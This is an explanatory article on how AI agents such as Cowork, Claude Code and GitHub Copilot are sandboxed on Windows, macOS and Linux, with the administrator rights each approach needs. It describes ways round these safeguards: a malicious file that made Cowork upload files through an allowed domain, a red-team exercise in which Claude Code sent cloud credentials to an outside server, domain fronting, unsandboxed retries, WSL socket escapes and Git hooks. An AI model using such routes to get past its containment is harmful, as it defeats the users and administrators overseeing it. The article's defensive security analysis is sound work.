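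According to Anthropic's requirements, a Windows Home computer with working virtualisation should run Cowork. A computer in S mode, a restricted setting found on some laptops, can't run Claude Desktop. Anthropic publishes a readiness check, a small program that tests a computer without installing anything.

### Installing it before the employee needs it

An IT department can complete both steps before Ben opens the app. It switches on Virtual Machine Platform across the company's computers and schedules a restart. It then uses management software such as Microsoft Intune to install Claude under the SYSTEM account (LocalSystem). Windows makes the app available to each person at their next sign-in, whether or not they have administrator rights. Ben can use the virtual machine without ever seeing a UAC prompt, but he can't change it.

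Intune's standard option for MSIX packages installs them separately for each user, so it fails for the standard users the IT department is trying to help. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude Desktop with Microsoft Intune (Win32 + auto-update)* provides scripts that install the package for the whole computer instead. Company policy can still cause problems after a successful installation. Organisations that control which accounts may sign in as a service have to add a built-in group for virtual machines to the list of allowed accounts. Similar policies affect Codex's sandbox accounts.

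By default, Claude Desktop checks for updates about every four hours and installs them itself. An administrator who approves the package once is therefore trusting Anthropic with future versions of the service. IT departments can turn off automatic updates and distribute new versions themselves, but then they have to keep up with security fixes.

University help pages show some of the work this creates for support staff. Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork*, from August 2026, covers the error "Missing HCS services: HNS, vmcompute, vfpext", which appears when the app has installed and chat works but Virtual Machine Platform is off. Few people would guess that cause from a list of Windows services. The page explains where to find the setting, reminds users to save their work before the restart, and asks anyone without an administrator password to contact the IT service desk. UT Dallas' *Claude Cowork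 Setup*, from the same month, explains the same change with a screenshot for nearly every step. Neither page gives the number of people who needed help, but both universities found the error common enough to write instructions for it.

Syracuse University disabled Cowork for everyone on its Claude plan, citing security and compliance concerns, according to the university's *Claude Cowork*. An employee there could not have used it even with full administrator rights.

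### Withholding Cowork when rights are missing

Unlike Codex's fallback, Anthropic's approach doesn't let Ben mistake a weak sandbox for a strong one, because Cowork runs its code in the virtual machine or not at all. He also has an accurate reason to give his IT department when he asks for help. But he loses the feature completely, including for tasks that a weaker sandbox might have handled safely enough.

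Withholding Cowork doesn't necessarily keep agents off the user's computer. Anthropic advises its government customers to set the app's home screen to chat only on computers that aren't ready for Cowork, but Claude Code stays available on them. Claude Code can run commands directly on the user's machine, and its sandbox doesn't use a virtual machine. Someone who can't use Cowork may therefore turn to a less isolated agent.

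Anthropic withholds much less in Claude Science, its app for scientific computing. The app installs without administrator rights and runs Claude's code in a sandbox built on Windows' own app isolation, according to Anthropic's *Run on Windows*. Python and R work straight away. An administrator must approve once before Claude Science can run Git or Command Prompt scripts, or change folders in PowerShell. Users who decline lose only those features.

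Claude Science shows that an agent on Windows doesn't always need a virtual machine or a privileged service. This is probably easier because Claude Science works mostly in two languages, which Anthropic can prepare for, while OpenAI couldn't prepare for the tools Codex might start. Cowork's users could ask for nearly as wide a range of work as Codex's users, but they are less likely to care which tools Claude uses.

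### A flaw in the privileged service

The Claude VM Service stays on the computer after setup, and earlier versions ran as SYSTEM, the most powerful local identity in Windows. On 13 May 2026, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2026-44470 Detail*, an entry about a flaw in the service. The service created files in a folder that ordinary users could change, without checking whether the folder was real or a link to somewhere else. A person without administrator rights could therefore make the service create a file in a part of the disk that was off limits to them, and might then have been able to gain much wider rights.

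GitHub, which hosts Anthropic's advisory, gave the flaw a severity score of 8.5 out of 10. An attacker needed an account on the computer, or a program running under one, but didn't need to trick anyone into clicking on anything. Anthropic fixed the problem in version 1.3834.0 of Claude Desktop.

The service was a confused deputy. It had a legitimate reason to write files and could write them almost anywhere, but it relied on a folder controlled by someone with far fewer rights. Because the service ran as SYSTEM, an ordinary file-handling mistake became a way to take over the computer. If the same code had run as Ben, a misleading link could only have led it to places that Ben could already write to.

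The package always includes the service, so people who used Claude only for chat also had the flaw. The consequences could have been worst on well-managed computers. Ben's employer had withheld administrator rights from him, then installed a program that could have given them to him or to malware running under his account. A colleague who had chosen Claude without Cowork wouldn't have had the service. Companies that had turned off automatic updates had to distribute the fix themselves.

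An agent could in principle have exploited this too, through the parts of Cowork that run on Windows. For instance, a malicious local MCP server would have had the necessary access. Code in the virtual machine should not have had that access, because it could reach only the folders Cowork shared with it.

The flaw didn't let code escape from the virtual machine, and the hypervisor worked as intended, so the flaw gives no reason to think that virtual machines isolate agents badly. Virtual machines also don't always need a service like this one. On Linux, according to Anthropic's *Install Claude Desktop*, an administrator adds the user to a group that may use the processor's virtualisation features, and Cowork can then start its virtual machine from the user's own account. Setup still requires an administrator, but a mistake in the program that starts the virtual machine would do less damage.

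The flaw shows the risk of leaving a service with SYSTEM rights in place, which Codex's one-time setup avoids. Fixing the missing check removes one way in, but another mistake in the service could be just as serious. A service account with fewer rights, of the kind Microsoft recommends, would limit the damage from undiscovered mistakes.

Anthropic takes this precaution in the script that deletes a user's leftover data after an uninstall. The script won't run as SYSTEM, because a user could replace one of the folders with a link and make SYSTEM delete something else. If it runs as Ben, it can delete only what Ben could delete anyway. IT departments have to run it separately for each user, which is less convenient than running it once for the whole computer.

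Cowork also had a weakness unrelated to administrator rights. The virtual machine blocked most internet traffic but had to allow connections to Anthropic's own servers. An outside security researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could cause Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork let the files through because the destination was on its list of permitted addresses. It now rejects requests that don't carry the session's own credentials. Anthropic's engineers concluded that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself", and CVE-2026-44470 also fits that description. The hypervisor had been tested for years, whereas Anthropic's service and network filter were new.

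### Moving the work to Anthropic's servers

Cowork can avoid the local virtual machine by running in the cloud. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that in July 2026 Anthropic made cloud sessions the default in a beta version and continued to support local ones. Since 6 October, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, all new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers. Users can't switch back, but they can finish tasks they had already started on their own computers.

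In the cloud, both the agent loop and the code run in a temporary sandbox, which Anthropic creates for each session and destroys afterwards. All traffic leaving the sandbox goes through a filter that the agent can't change. Ben can start a task from a browser or a phone, and his computer doesn't need Virtual Machine Platform or a service running as SYSTEM. If malicious code breaks out of the sandbox, it ends up on Anthropic's infrastructure and not on Ben's laptop.

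Anthropic presents the change mainly as a convenience, since tasks continue when the laptop is closed. Its Windows installation page doesn't fully reflect the change. Installing the full desktop package still requires an administrator because it includes the service, and the page still lists Cowork on desktop as unavailable to people who can't get approval. Cloud tasks need the desktop app to reach files on the user's computer. Someone with a standard account can therefore use Cowork in a browser without an administrator, but may still need one before Cowork can work on a local folder.

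The cloud version also sends more data to Anthropic. In a local session, anything the model reads normally leaves the computer, but a script can process a file without showing the model all of it. If Ben asks for the total of a spreadsheet with 50,000 rows, the script can read every row in the virtual machine and pass only the total to Claude. In a cloud session, Anthropic fetches a copy of the whole spreadsheet.

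Cowork fetches only the files it needs, and only from folders Ben has connected. When he deletes a task, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*. On personal plans, a privacy setting determines whether Anthropic may use his conversations to improve its models. On Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic doesn't use them for training. All of this depends on Anthropic keeping its promises and securing its servers, and Ben can't check either.

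In *How we contain Claude across products*, a blog post about Anthropic's article of the same name, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) complained that companies rarely document their sandboxes thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them. He praised Anthropic for doing better. Customers can test whether the documentation is accurate when a sandbox runs on their own computers, but they have far less opportunity to do that on Anthropic's servers, where their EDR software can't run either.

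Cowork stores the history of local sessions on each employee's computer, where administrators can't centrally delete it, and saves the history of cloud sessions to the employee's Claude account. For someone with one old laptop and no IT support, the cloud is probably safer, because it avoids a privileged service that they couldn't maintain. A company with strict rules about where its data goes may reasonably prefer to run the service and keep sessions local.

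Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can turn Cowork's cloud sessions on or off, but individual subscribers cannot. The sessions are on by default for Team plans and off for Enterprise plans. Anthropic directs individual subscribers to Claude Code if they want new tasks to stay on their own computers, but switching means losing Cowork's virtual machine as well as its cloud sessions.

Health organisations that apply Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of medical records, can't use Cowork in the cloud, and no setting can turn it on. They can still run Cowork locally, but an administrator has to install the service on each Windows laptop first.

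## Claude Code: a sandbox built mostly from unprivileged tools

Claude Code can sandbox its shell commands without a virtual machine or a privileged service. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, both of which an ordinary user can run. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced the sandbox that October as a way to make the agent safer while interrupting users less. A Mac user can turn it on without an administrator. On recent versions of Ubuntu, setup can require an administrator twice. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2.

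### How the sandbox confines a command

Suppose Alice runs her Python tests again, this time in Claude Code with the sandbox on. According to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can by default write only to her working folder, any folders she has added and a temporary folder, but it can read almost the whole disk. In the ordinary permission mode, it can't contact a new website until she approves. The same limits apply to every process the command starts.

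On macOS, Claude Code starts the command under a set of Seatbelt rules, and the kernel refuses any access that the rules don't allow. The rules also block Apple Events, the messages that one Mac program uses to control another. Otherwise, a sandboxed command could get an unsandboxed program to do things the command can't do itself.

Bubblewrap instead uses namespaces, a Linux feature that gives a group of processes its own view of part of the system. For the sandboxed command, most folders on the disk are read-only and the network has no connection to the outside.

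On both systems, sandboxed programs can reach the network only through a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, a small program called `socat` relays the traffic to the proxy. The proxy checks each site's name against Alice's list of allowed domains, which starts empty. Claude Code directs ordinary tools to the proxy with environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`, which Codex's unelevated Windows sandbox also uses.

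Here, though, a program that ignores the variables can't connect, because it has no direct route to the network. Alice's test can write `results.txt`, but when it opens its own connection to the server abroad, Linux reports that the network is unreachable. OpenAI needed an administrator to get that result on Windows, but on macOS and Linux a program can impose it on the commands it starts.

Plain `ssh` and most database drivers also ignore the variables, so the strictness makes them fail even if Alice has allowed the server.

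By default, the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can check which site a command asks for but not what the command sends there. If Alice allows `github.com`, a malicious test might be able to upload her files to somebody else's GitHub account. A program may also be able to use domain fronting, giving the proxy the name of an allowed site but reaching a different one behind the same provider.

The more a command can read, the more it could leak, and by default it can read a lot. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block, so Alice has to name them herself. On Linux she can also mask a credential, so that the command sees a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real key only in requests to sites she has chosen. Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic.

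In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but asked it to read a file of Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little basis for treating them as suspicious. With the default sandbox on, a shell command could still have read the file, but sending it to an unfamiliar server would have needed separate approval.

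Like Codex's sandboxes, this one blocks changes to some files in Alice's project, including Git's automatic scripts, shell startup files and Claude Code's settings.

### What stays outside the sandbox

The sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run in the main Claude Code process under its permission rules. If Alice hides her SSH keys from sandboxed commands, that setting doesn't stop the built-in Read tool from reading them, and her list of allowed domains doesn't limit the web-fetching tool.

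Local MCP servers have Alice's full access, and so do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain points. Attackers could once exploit this by putting a hook in a project's settings file, because Claude Code read the file at startup and ran the hook before asking the developer whether to trust the folder. Anthropic received three reports of flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it processes a project's settings.

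Shell commands can leave the sandbox too. Docker doesn't work inside it, for example, so developers who need Docker have to list its commands as exceptions. When any other command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. In the ordinary mode, Alice then sees a prompt labelled "unsandboxed". But if she already has a rule allowing `curl` commands, that rule also approves an unsandboxed `curl`, and she sees no prompt.

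A persuasive malicious instruction or a tired user's approval can therefore get a command out of the sandbox. Anthropic contrasts this with the first version of Cowork. Alice can turn off the retry with the `allowUnsandboxedCommands` setting, but the exceptions she has listed still apply.

She can also run all of Claude Code, including its file tools and hooks, inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime. The runtime also uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so it needs no more authority than the shell sandbox. For unattended work, Anthropic considers the shell sandbox alone insufficient and recommends either the runtime, a container, or a virtual machine.

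On Linux, the runtime lists protected files once, at launch, and misses any that appear later, such as those in a project that Claude downloads during a session. Seatbelt, on macOS, covers these files too because it checks each time a program tries to write to a file.

### What each platform requires

| Platform | Mechanism | What someone must install or change | Administrator needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
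| macOS | Seatbelt | Nothing | No |
| Most Linux systems | bubblewrap | `bubblewrap` and `socat` | Yes, unless both are already there |
| Ubuntu 24.04 and later | bubblewrap | The same packages and an AppArmor profile | Yes |
| WSL2 | bubblewrap | WSL2 and the Linux packages; on recent Ubuntu, often the profile too | Yes |
| Windows without WSL2 | None | No sandbox available | Not applicable |

Bubblewrap runs without administrator rights, but Linux package managers normally need root to install it. Alice can install it on her own laptop by typing her password once, while a student on a shared university server has to ask an administrator.

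WSL2 users should also install an optional filter that blocks Unix sockets, which are channels between programs on the same computer. WSL2 uses one of these sockets to start Windows programs from Linux. Without the filter, a sandboxed Linux command can launch PowerShell on the Windows side, where bubblewrap can't control it.

Anthropic stated in October 2026 that Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox on native Windows. The company's comparison of isolation methods still ruled out native Windows on 19 November. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2026) lists many Windows changes in version 2.1.335, from early December, but no sandbox.

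Anthropic has begun work on a Windows version of its separate sandbox runtime. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an outside review, describes an alpha release that uses a dedicated account, which would require the administrator step that Claude Code avoids on a Mac.

Landstrip, an independent sandbox for coding agents, ran into the same problem. It can use Windows' AppContainer without elevation, but AppContainer's network permissions can't allow one server and block another. Landstrip calls the necessary firewall rules "unsuitable for an unprivileged agent sandbox runtime" because they require elevation. Its alternative is a one-time installation, approved through a UAC prompt, that creates separate accounts, adds lasting firewall rules and copies a protected program for starting commands. This closely resembles OpenAI's design for Codex, which suggests that the administrator step is due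 more to how Windows works than to OpenAI's own choices.

### Why Ubuntu restricts bubblewrap

Before bubblewrap starts a command, it has to change the command's view of the filesystem and disconnect it from the network. Linux normally lets only root do either, so bubblewrap creates a user namespace, where it has root's powers. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* calls this root access fictitious, because the real user's permissions still determine which files the process can open.

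But the process can also reach more kernel bugs, and exploiting one may give it real root privileges. In 2023 Ubuntu cited a Google report in which 44% of the exploits Google saw needed unprivileged user namespaces. Restricting these namespaces would block a common method of attack, but it wouldn't necessarily stop 44% of attacks, since some attackers would find another method.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, used to have only a switch that turned the feature off for every unprivileged program. Using it broke desktop environments and container tools, so it was useful only in an emergency. Ubuntu 23.10 introduced a more selective control, which Canonical turned on by default in Ubuntu 24.04. It works through AppArmor, a Linux security system that applies a profile of rules to a program based on the program's file path.

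A program without a suitable profile can still create a user namespace there, but it gets none of root's powers inside, according to a message published by the security project Openwall (2024). Bubblewrap needs those powers to build the sandbox, so such a namespace is useless to it.

Many legitimate programs also need user namespaces. Chrome uses them to isolate web pages, so Ubuntu ships a profile that lets it keep doing so, along with profiles for Firefox, Slack and others. Bubblewrap didn't get a profile because, as Garcia explained in *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, it is included in Ubuntu Desktop by default and can launch any program inside a new user namespace. If Ubuntu exempted bubblewrap, malware could avoid the restriction by starting itself through it.

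The restriction can disable other people's security measures. In the discussion below Garcia's report, Martin Pitt described how it broke Cockpit, a server management tool that uses a user namespace to isolate its web server and a browser. Pitt considered that isolation crucial to Cockpit's security. Adding a profile fixed the problem, and a developer of the restriction confirmed that this was the intended fix.

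For Claude Code, administrators fix this by adding the AppArmor profile that Ubuntu decided not to ship. Anthropic provides a short file that lets `/usr/bin/bwrap` use user namespaces and leaves it otherwise unconfined. Saving the file and reloading AppArmor both require root.

According to Anthropic, the profile applies only to bubblewrap, not to the commands inside the sandbox. That doesn't fully answer Garcia's objection, because other programs on the computer can also start bubblewrap, with any options. An administrator who installs the profile therefore contains the agent better but loses some protection against other programs.

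Ubuntu requires root for this deliberately. A message on Launchpad, the site where Ubuntu's developers track bugs, says that exploit code could otherwise give itself an exception. The message also says the process isn't user-friendly. The developers want to replace it with something closer to macOS, where the user gets a notification and can then allow the program in a security centre.

How much protection the administrator gives up depends on the computer. Researchers at the security company Qualys found three ways around the restriction, and Ubuntu acknowledges that an attacker could misuse the existing profiles for two programs in a standard installation, the BusyBox shell and the Nautilus file manager. One more exception therefore probably weakens an ordinary laptop's security only slightly, and a working sandbox is worth having for an agent that runs unfamiliar code every day. The exception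 may not be worthwhile on a shared server, where one user's kernel exploit endangers everybody, particularly if the administrator has already removed the other two profiles.

Administrators have some alternatives:

- They can use a stricter bubblewrap profile from the AppArmor project. Ubuntu's developers planned theirs to deny root's powers to the programs that bubblewrap launches, which would meet Garcia's objection. Ubuntu recommends that only people who know AppArmor well install the profile by hand, since other programs also rely on bubblewrap.
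- They can turn the restriction off for the whole computer. Ubuntu's release notes, which Launchpad reproduces, warn that this removes the protection against kernel exploits that use the feature. It is hard to justify for Claude Code, which needs only one exception.
- They can install bubblewrap in "setuid" mode, in which it starts as root whoever runs it. It then doesn't depend on unprivileged user namespaces, but its own mistakes become more dangerous. Ubuntu's *USN-8288-1* (2026) fixed a flaw, present only in this mode, that could let a local attacker bypass the sandbox's restrictions.

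Codex users on Linux may face the same choice, since OpenAI moved Codex's Linux sandbox to bubblewrap in version 0.115.

### Landlock as an alternative

Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up its own permissions, avoids this dispute because it doesn't need a user namespace. Ubuntu's restriction therefore doesn't affect it, and nobody has to add a profile. Using Landlock also doesn't give a process access to parts of the kernel normally reserved for root.

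Landlock can replace only part of what bubblewrap does. It blocks access to things already visible to a process, whereas bubblewrap can give the process a different disk and an empty network. The difference matters most for the proxy. Landlock's network rules refer only to ports, so a rule that lets a command reach a proxy on port 3128 of Alice's computer also lets it reach port 3128 on any other computer, where an attacker could run a server. With bubblewrap, the command has no route to the attacker's computer.

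A developer can fill the gap with other tools. Jarkko Sakkinen, who announced Landstrip's support for rule files written for Anthropic's runtime, combines Landlock on Linux with seccomp notifications. These notifications let a supervising program decide whether individual requests to the kernel may proceed. This combination avoids the administrator step on Ubuntu, but it adds supervisor code that must make those decisions correctly.

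### Off by default, and open when it fails

Most of these protections work only when Claude Code's sandbox is on. It is off by default, even on a Mac, where it needs no installation. To turn it on, Alice has to type `/sandbox` and choose a mode, or change a settings file.

If bubblewrap is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, even if the user has turned it on. For example, if Alice copies her settings from her Mac to a new Linux machine and forgets to install the packages, her commands run with full access. To prevent Claude Code from starting without the sandbox, she has to set `failIfUnavailable` to true. Employers can enforce this through managed settings, but Claude Code then won't start on Windows outside WSL2.

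Permission prompts make this failure less serious. Claude Code skips them only for commands that run inside the sandbox, so Alice should see more prompts on the new machine and might work out why. This doesn't help users who turned prompts off because they believed the sandbox was protecting them.

Ubuntu's restriction probably causes a different failure. Claude Code's startup check looks for missing packages, so it would probably pass if bubblewrap were installed but blocked by AppArmor. The sandbox would appear ready, but each command would fail, and Claude might offer to rerun it outside the sandbox. If it did, Alice would be approving unsandboxed commands one at a time because an AppArmor profile was missing.

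Failing open is a defensible default for a developer who reads each prompt. For unattended work, `failIfUnavailable` is the better choice, and it has almost no downside for an individual Mac user.

### What the 84% figure measures

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The article gives no sample size, time period or method, and the projects and habits of Anthropic's staff may differ from those of other developers.

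A large reduction is also partly built into the design, because in the sandbox's "auto-allow" mode Claude Code stops asking about most commands that run inside it. The figure therefore mainly shows how much of the staff's work fitted within the sandbox's limits. That is useful to know, because a sandbox that constantly blocked legitimate work would have produced far more requests for exceptions.

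The 84% figure measures the drop in permission prompts, not safety, although Anthropic wrote that sandboxing "safely" reduces prompts. Suppose Alice would have seen 100 prompts without the sandbox and sees 16 with it. If she approved 93% of prompts, like Claude Code's users overall, she would have refused 7 of the original 100. We can't tell from the 84% figure whether those 7 are among the 16 she still sees. If they aren't, the sandbox has to contain the harm, and it can't always do so. For instance, it would let Claude run `git reset --hard`, which discards her uncommitted changes to the project.

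Anthropic also did not report whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully, how many attacks the sandbox stopped, or how many customers had turned it on. The 2025 article claimed that sandboxing fully isolates even a successful malicious instruction, but Anthropic's current documentation warns that the sandbox "is not a complete isolation boundary".

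## Microsoft: building agent isolation into Windows

OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Cowork need an administrator on Windows because Codex adds accounts and firewall rules and Cowork adds a service. Microsoft can build the equivalent into Windows and deliver it through Windows Update, which already has administrator rights. Its agent workspace, from late 2025, gives an agent its own account and desktop once an administrator has turned on a setting. Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), from 2026, let a program request a sandbox from Windows, and the simplest kind doesn't need an administrator on a recent version of Windows.

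### Agent workspace

Microsoft designed agent workspace for Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks, types and scrolls in a user's programs to sort files or send emails. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) announced the workspace that October, and people who test early versions of Windows through the Insider programme began receiving it in November.

A Windows setting called "Experimental agentic features" turns on agent isolation. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), only an administrator can enable the setting, and it applies to everyone who uses the computer, including people with standard accounts. Windows can then create a standard account for each agent and run the agent in a separate session while the user keeps working in their own.

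The setting also lets agents ask for access to six folders in the user's profile:

- Documents
- Downloads
- Desktop
- Music
- Pictures
- Videos

Microsoft describes the setting as a security feature with "no AI capabilities on its own", but Copilot Actions can't work on local files until an administrator turns it on. One approval therefore enables both the agent and its containment. The advantage is that nobody can run Copilot Actions on local files without the containment. The drawback is that the administrator decides for everyone who uses the computer. If Alice turns the setting on for herself on a family laptop, she also turns it on for her children.

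In the first preview, turning on the setting gave agents read and write access to the six folders, and that access could be withdrawn only by turning the setting off. Since a December 2025 preview build, Windows has by default asked the user before giving an agent access. For each agent, a user can choose whether Windows always allows access, asks every time or never allows it. The choice covers all six folders as a group, so a user who lets an agent into Downloads also lets it into Documents.

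Those folders hold most of the files an ordinary person would miss if an agent deleted them. They don't include the parts of the profile where browsers and developer tools usually keep passwords and keys. In that respect agent workspace is stricter than Codex, which by default lets its sandbox accounts read most of the profile. Agents can also use any app installed for all users and open any folder that every signed-in user can open.

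Two of Microsoft's design principles are that an agent must never have more rights than the person it works for, and that administrators and LocalSystem should have no special access to an agent. The second will be hard to achieve on Windows because an administrator can take control of any file. A company's IT staff may also want special access to investigate an agent that has misbehaved.

### How MXC confines a command

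MXC is open-source software that developers build into their agents. The developer supplies a policy that lists the folders a command may read or change and specifies whether it may use resources such as the network and the clipboard. MXC applies the policy with whatever isolation the computer offers. By default, it uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, as Claude Code does.

**Process isolation.** On Windows, the default is a sandbox based on AppContainer. OpenAI rejected AppContainer for Codex because a developer has to list an agent's needs in advance. MXC still requires a list but makes it easier to write. Its software development kit (SDK) can find the developer tools on a computer and add them to the policy as read-only, and an agent can generate a new policy for each command.

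Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, examined the source code and found three ways in which MXC can isolate a process on Windows. It uses the first one available:

1. With BaseContainer, MXC passes the whole policy to Windows in a single call, and Windows creates the restricted process.
2. MXC creates the AppContainer itself, and a Windows component called the Brokered File System checks its access to files. Microsoft leaves this option out of MXC's standard build.
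3. MXC creates the AppContainer and edits the permissions on the user's real files.

The third method is necessary on some computers because, as Microsoft's *Implementing an AppContainer* explains, an AppContainer can use a file only if the file's access control list includes it. MXC adds an entry for each folder in the policy and removes it afterwards. If the agent crashes first, the next time MXC starts, it uses a saved record to remove the leftover entries.

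AppContainer can also block network access without an administrator. A process in an AppContainer can connect to the internet only if it has the `internetClient` permission, which MXC can withhold. OpenAI needed a separate account and a firewall rule to do the same. Allowing only one website is harder. Windows Firewall can match rules to an AppContainer's SID, which it couldn't do with Codex's synthetic SID, but adding those rules still requires an administrator.

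**Session isolation** suits agents that run for a long time or start many programs. MXC asks Windows to create a temporary account, shares the chosen folders with it, runs the agent's program in a session under that account, and has Windows remove the account at the end. Creating an account normally requires administrator rights, but here a Windows component does it for the program that asked. Holmwood doesn't mention a UAC prompt. That component, whose source code isn't part of MXC, determines how much power the temporary account has. The design resembles agent workspace, though the first version of session isolation didn't support interactive desktops.

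With process isolation, the agent's commands still run on the same kernel as everything else. When Microsoft announced MXC in June 2026, it cited research showing that language models were getting better at escaping sandboxes, and it put micro-VMs on its roadmap. A micro-VM is a virtual machine with only enough of an operating system to run a small workload.

MXC already contains two experimental versions, NanVix and Hyperlight. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, a set of notes on the project, Microsoft's documentation states that NanVix starts in about 100 milliseconds and uses about 100 MB of memory. That is far less memory than Cowork's virtual machine uses. NanVix copies the permitted folders into the virtual machine and copies any changes back when the program exits normally.

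MXC can also run commands in Windows Sandbox, the disposable virtual machine that OpenAI considered for Codex, or in a Linux container inside WSL. In the version Holmwood examined, MXC reused the same Windows Sandbox for successive commands, so one command's changes could affect the next. These options were still experimental in October 2026.

### Elevation, Windows versions and host preparation

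How much a user needs an administrator depends on which form of isolation their computer supports.

| Option | Windows version | Administrator step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent workspace | Insider preview, as of December 2025 | Turn on the setting, once per computer |
| Process isolation with BaseContainer | For Copilot: Windows 11 25H2 or 26H1 with recent updates | None |
| Process isolation with edited permissions | Windows 11 24H2 or later | Run the host-preparation tool |
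| Session isolation | Insider preview, build 26300.8553 or later | None described |
| Windows Sandbox | Pro or Enterprise | Turn on the Windows feature |
| Micro-VMs | A version with Windows Hypervisor Platform | Turn on the Windows feature |

The virtual machines bring back a familiar administrator step because MXC doesn't enable virtualisation. Somebody has to do that separately, as with Cowork.

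Microsoft supplies the host-preparation tool, `wxc-host-prep.exe`, as a separate program with MXC. Crabbox's *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, the guide to a developer tool that can run commands through MXC, tells users to run `wxc-host-prep.exe prepare-system-drive` as an administrator before they use the method that edits file permissions. The command probably adds permission entries near the top of the system drive, where an ordinary user can't change permissions, so that an AppContainer can reach the folders below. When MXC runs a command, it adds entries to the project and tool folders. Adding them to Alice's own project folder shouldn't require elevation.

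Crabbox's developers turn this method off by default and advise people to use it only on an isolated, disposable computer. The advice is sensible for preview software that changes permissions on a disk other people may share. But it makes the method less useful to employees with older laptops, who would need an administrator's help to get a sandbox that the developers don't recommend for them.

The newer method could fail even when the version number was suitable. On standard Windows 11 24H2 and 25H2 images from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, MXC 0.6.1 reported that BaseContainer was available, but commands failed because the Windows features it depends on were disabled. Crabbox therefore tests a computer by starting a harmless sandbox rather than relying on MXC's report.

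### GitHub Copilot's local sandbox

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, uses MXC to confine its coding agent, Copilot. In June 2026, GitHub released a preview of the local sandbox that covered only the shell commands Copilot ran. In August, the Windows version still required an Insider build, according to *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing*, another page of developer's notes. GitHub made the sandbox generally available on 7 October, the same day that Microsoft released the first stable MXC SDK.

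According to GitHub's *Using local sandboxing*, Copilot's sandbox requires Windows version 25H2 with update KB5124010 or later, or version 26H1 with KB5124006 or later. The computer must also support BaseContainer, so Copilot's users don't need the host-preparation tool. Alice turns the sandbox on by typing `/sandbox enable`. Ben, who has a standard account, can do the same if his employer has installed the update.

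Suppose Alice asks Copilot to run her Python tests. The tests can write to her working folder, temporary folders and some shared caches. They can read the rest of her project and the locations where her developer tools keep their files, but not her whole home folder. This default is narrower than in Codex or Claude Code, where commands can read almost everything. The tests can still read some secrets, because package managers store access tokens among the files Copilot makes readable.

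The test creates `results.txt` and then connects directly to the server abroad. The connection succeeds because Copilot allows outbound connections by default. If Alice turns them off, it should fail even though the test ignores proxy settings.

She may instead want her tests to reach only the site that hosts Python packages. On macOS and Linux, Copilot sends every connection through a proxy that checks her list of permitted sites. On Windows, GitHub's *Configuring local sandbox settings* warns that a program can ignore the proxy and connect directly. The malicious test would get through, as it did in Codex's unelevated sandbox. Copilot users on Windows can reliably block all internet access, but hostile code can bypass a block that permits only selected sites.

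Copilot is also more permissive than Codex and Claude Code about Git. By default, a sandboxed command can change everything in the project's `.git` folder, including the automatic scripts that the other two products protect, so a malicious test could use one of these scripts to escape the sandbox later. Making the scripts' folder read-only should reduce this risk but would break tools that install them for her.

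If Windows can't enforce the sandbox policy, Copilot doesn't run the command, and Alice sees a message that her platform or policy is unsupported. This is safer than Claude Code's default, but it protects only people who have turned on Copilot's sandbox, which is off by default.

When the sandbox blocks a command that might work outside it, Copilot can ask Alice to approve another attempt. On supported versions of Windows, Copilot first relaxes the limits on files and processes but keeps the network limits. If that isn't enough, the same approval lets Copilot run the command without a sandbox. The command then has Alice's ordinary rights and can read her real credentials, but it doesn't get administrator rights.

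In August, *GitHub Copilot Sandboxing* reported that Copilot's own file tools ran inside the main Copilot program, where the operating system didn't apply the sandbox's limits. Copilot itself checked the policy, much as Claude Code does for its built-in tools.

Copilot can mask Alice's Git credentials, much as Claude Code can on Linux, but a command's tools must trust the proxy's certificate for this to work. Copilot supplies a temporary certificate file, but some tools don't use it. Alice can also add the certificate to Windows' own list of trusted certificates, an optional step that needs an administrator's approval.

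That would also make programs outside Copilot trust the certificate. Anyone who stole the proxy's signing key could then impersonate websites to those programs, so most users should skip this step unless a tool they need fails without it. To use credential masking on Windows, Alice also has to allow local network access, which lets commands connect to other devices on her private network, such as a file server.

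### The preview warning and its removal

As of June 2026, Microsoft warned on the project's GitHub front page that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It knew that some of the policies MXC generated were too permissive. Microsoft was much more confident about agent workspace, which it said relied on recognised security boundaries whose flaws it would fix under its usual rules.

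Microsoft removed the MXC warning on 6 October, the day before the stable release. *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)* reports that no isolation method changed at that moment. The software had, however, changed since June:

- MXC could now block access to particular files and folders on Windows. In June it could only list the ones that a command was allowed to use.
- On Linux, a program that ignored the proxy could no longer reach the internet directly.
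- Microsoft released SDKs for three programming languages and promised to keep version 1 compatible with programs that used it.
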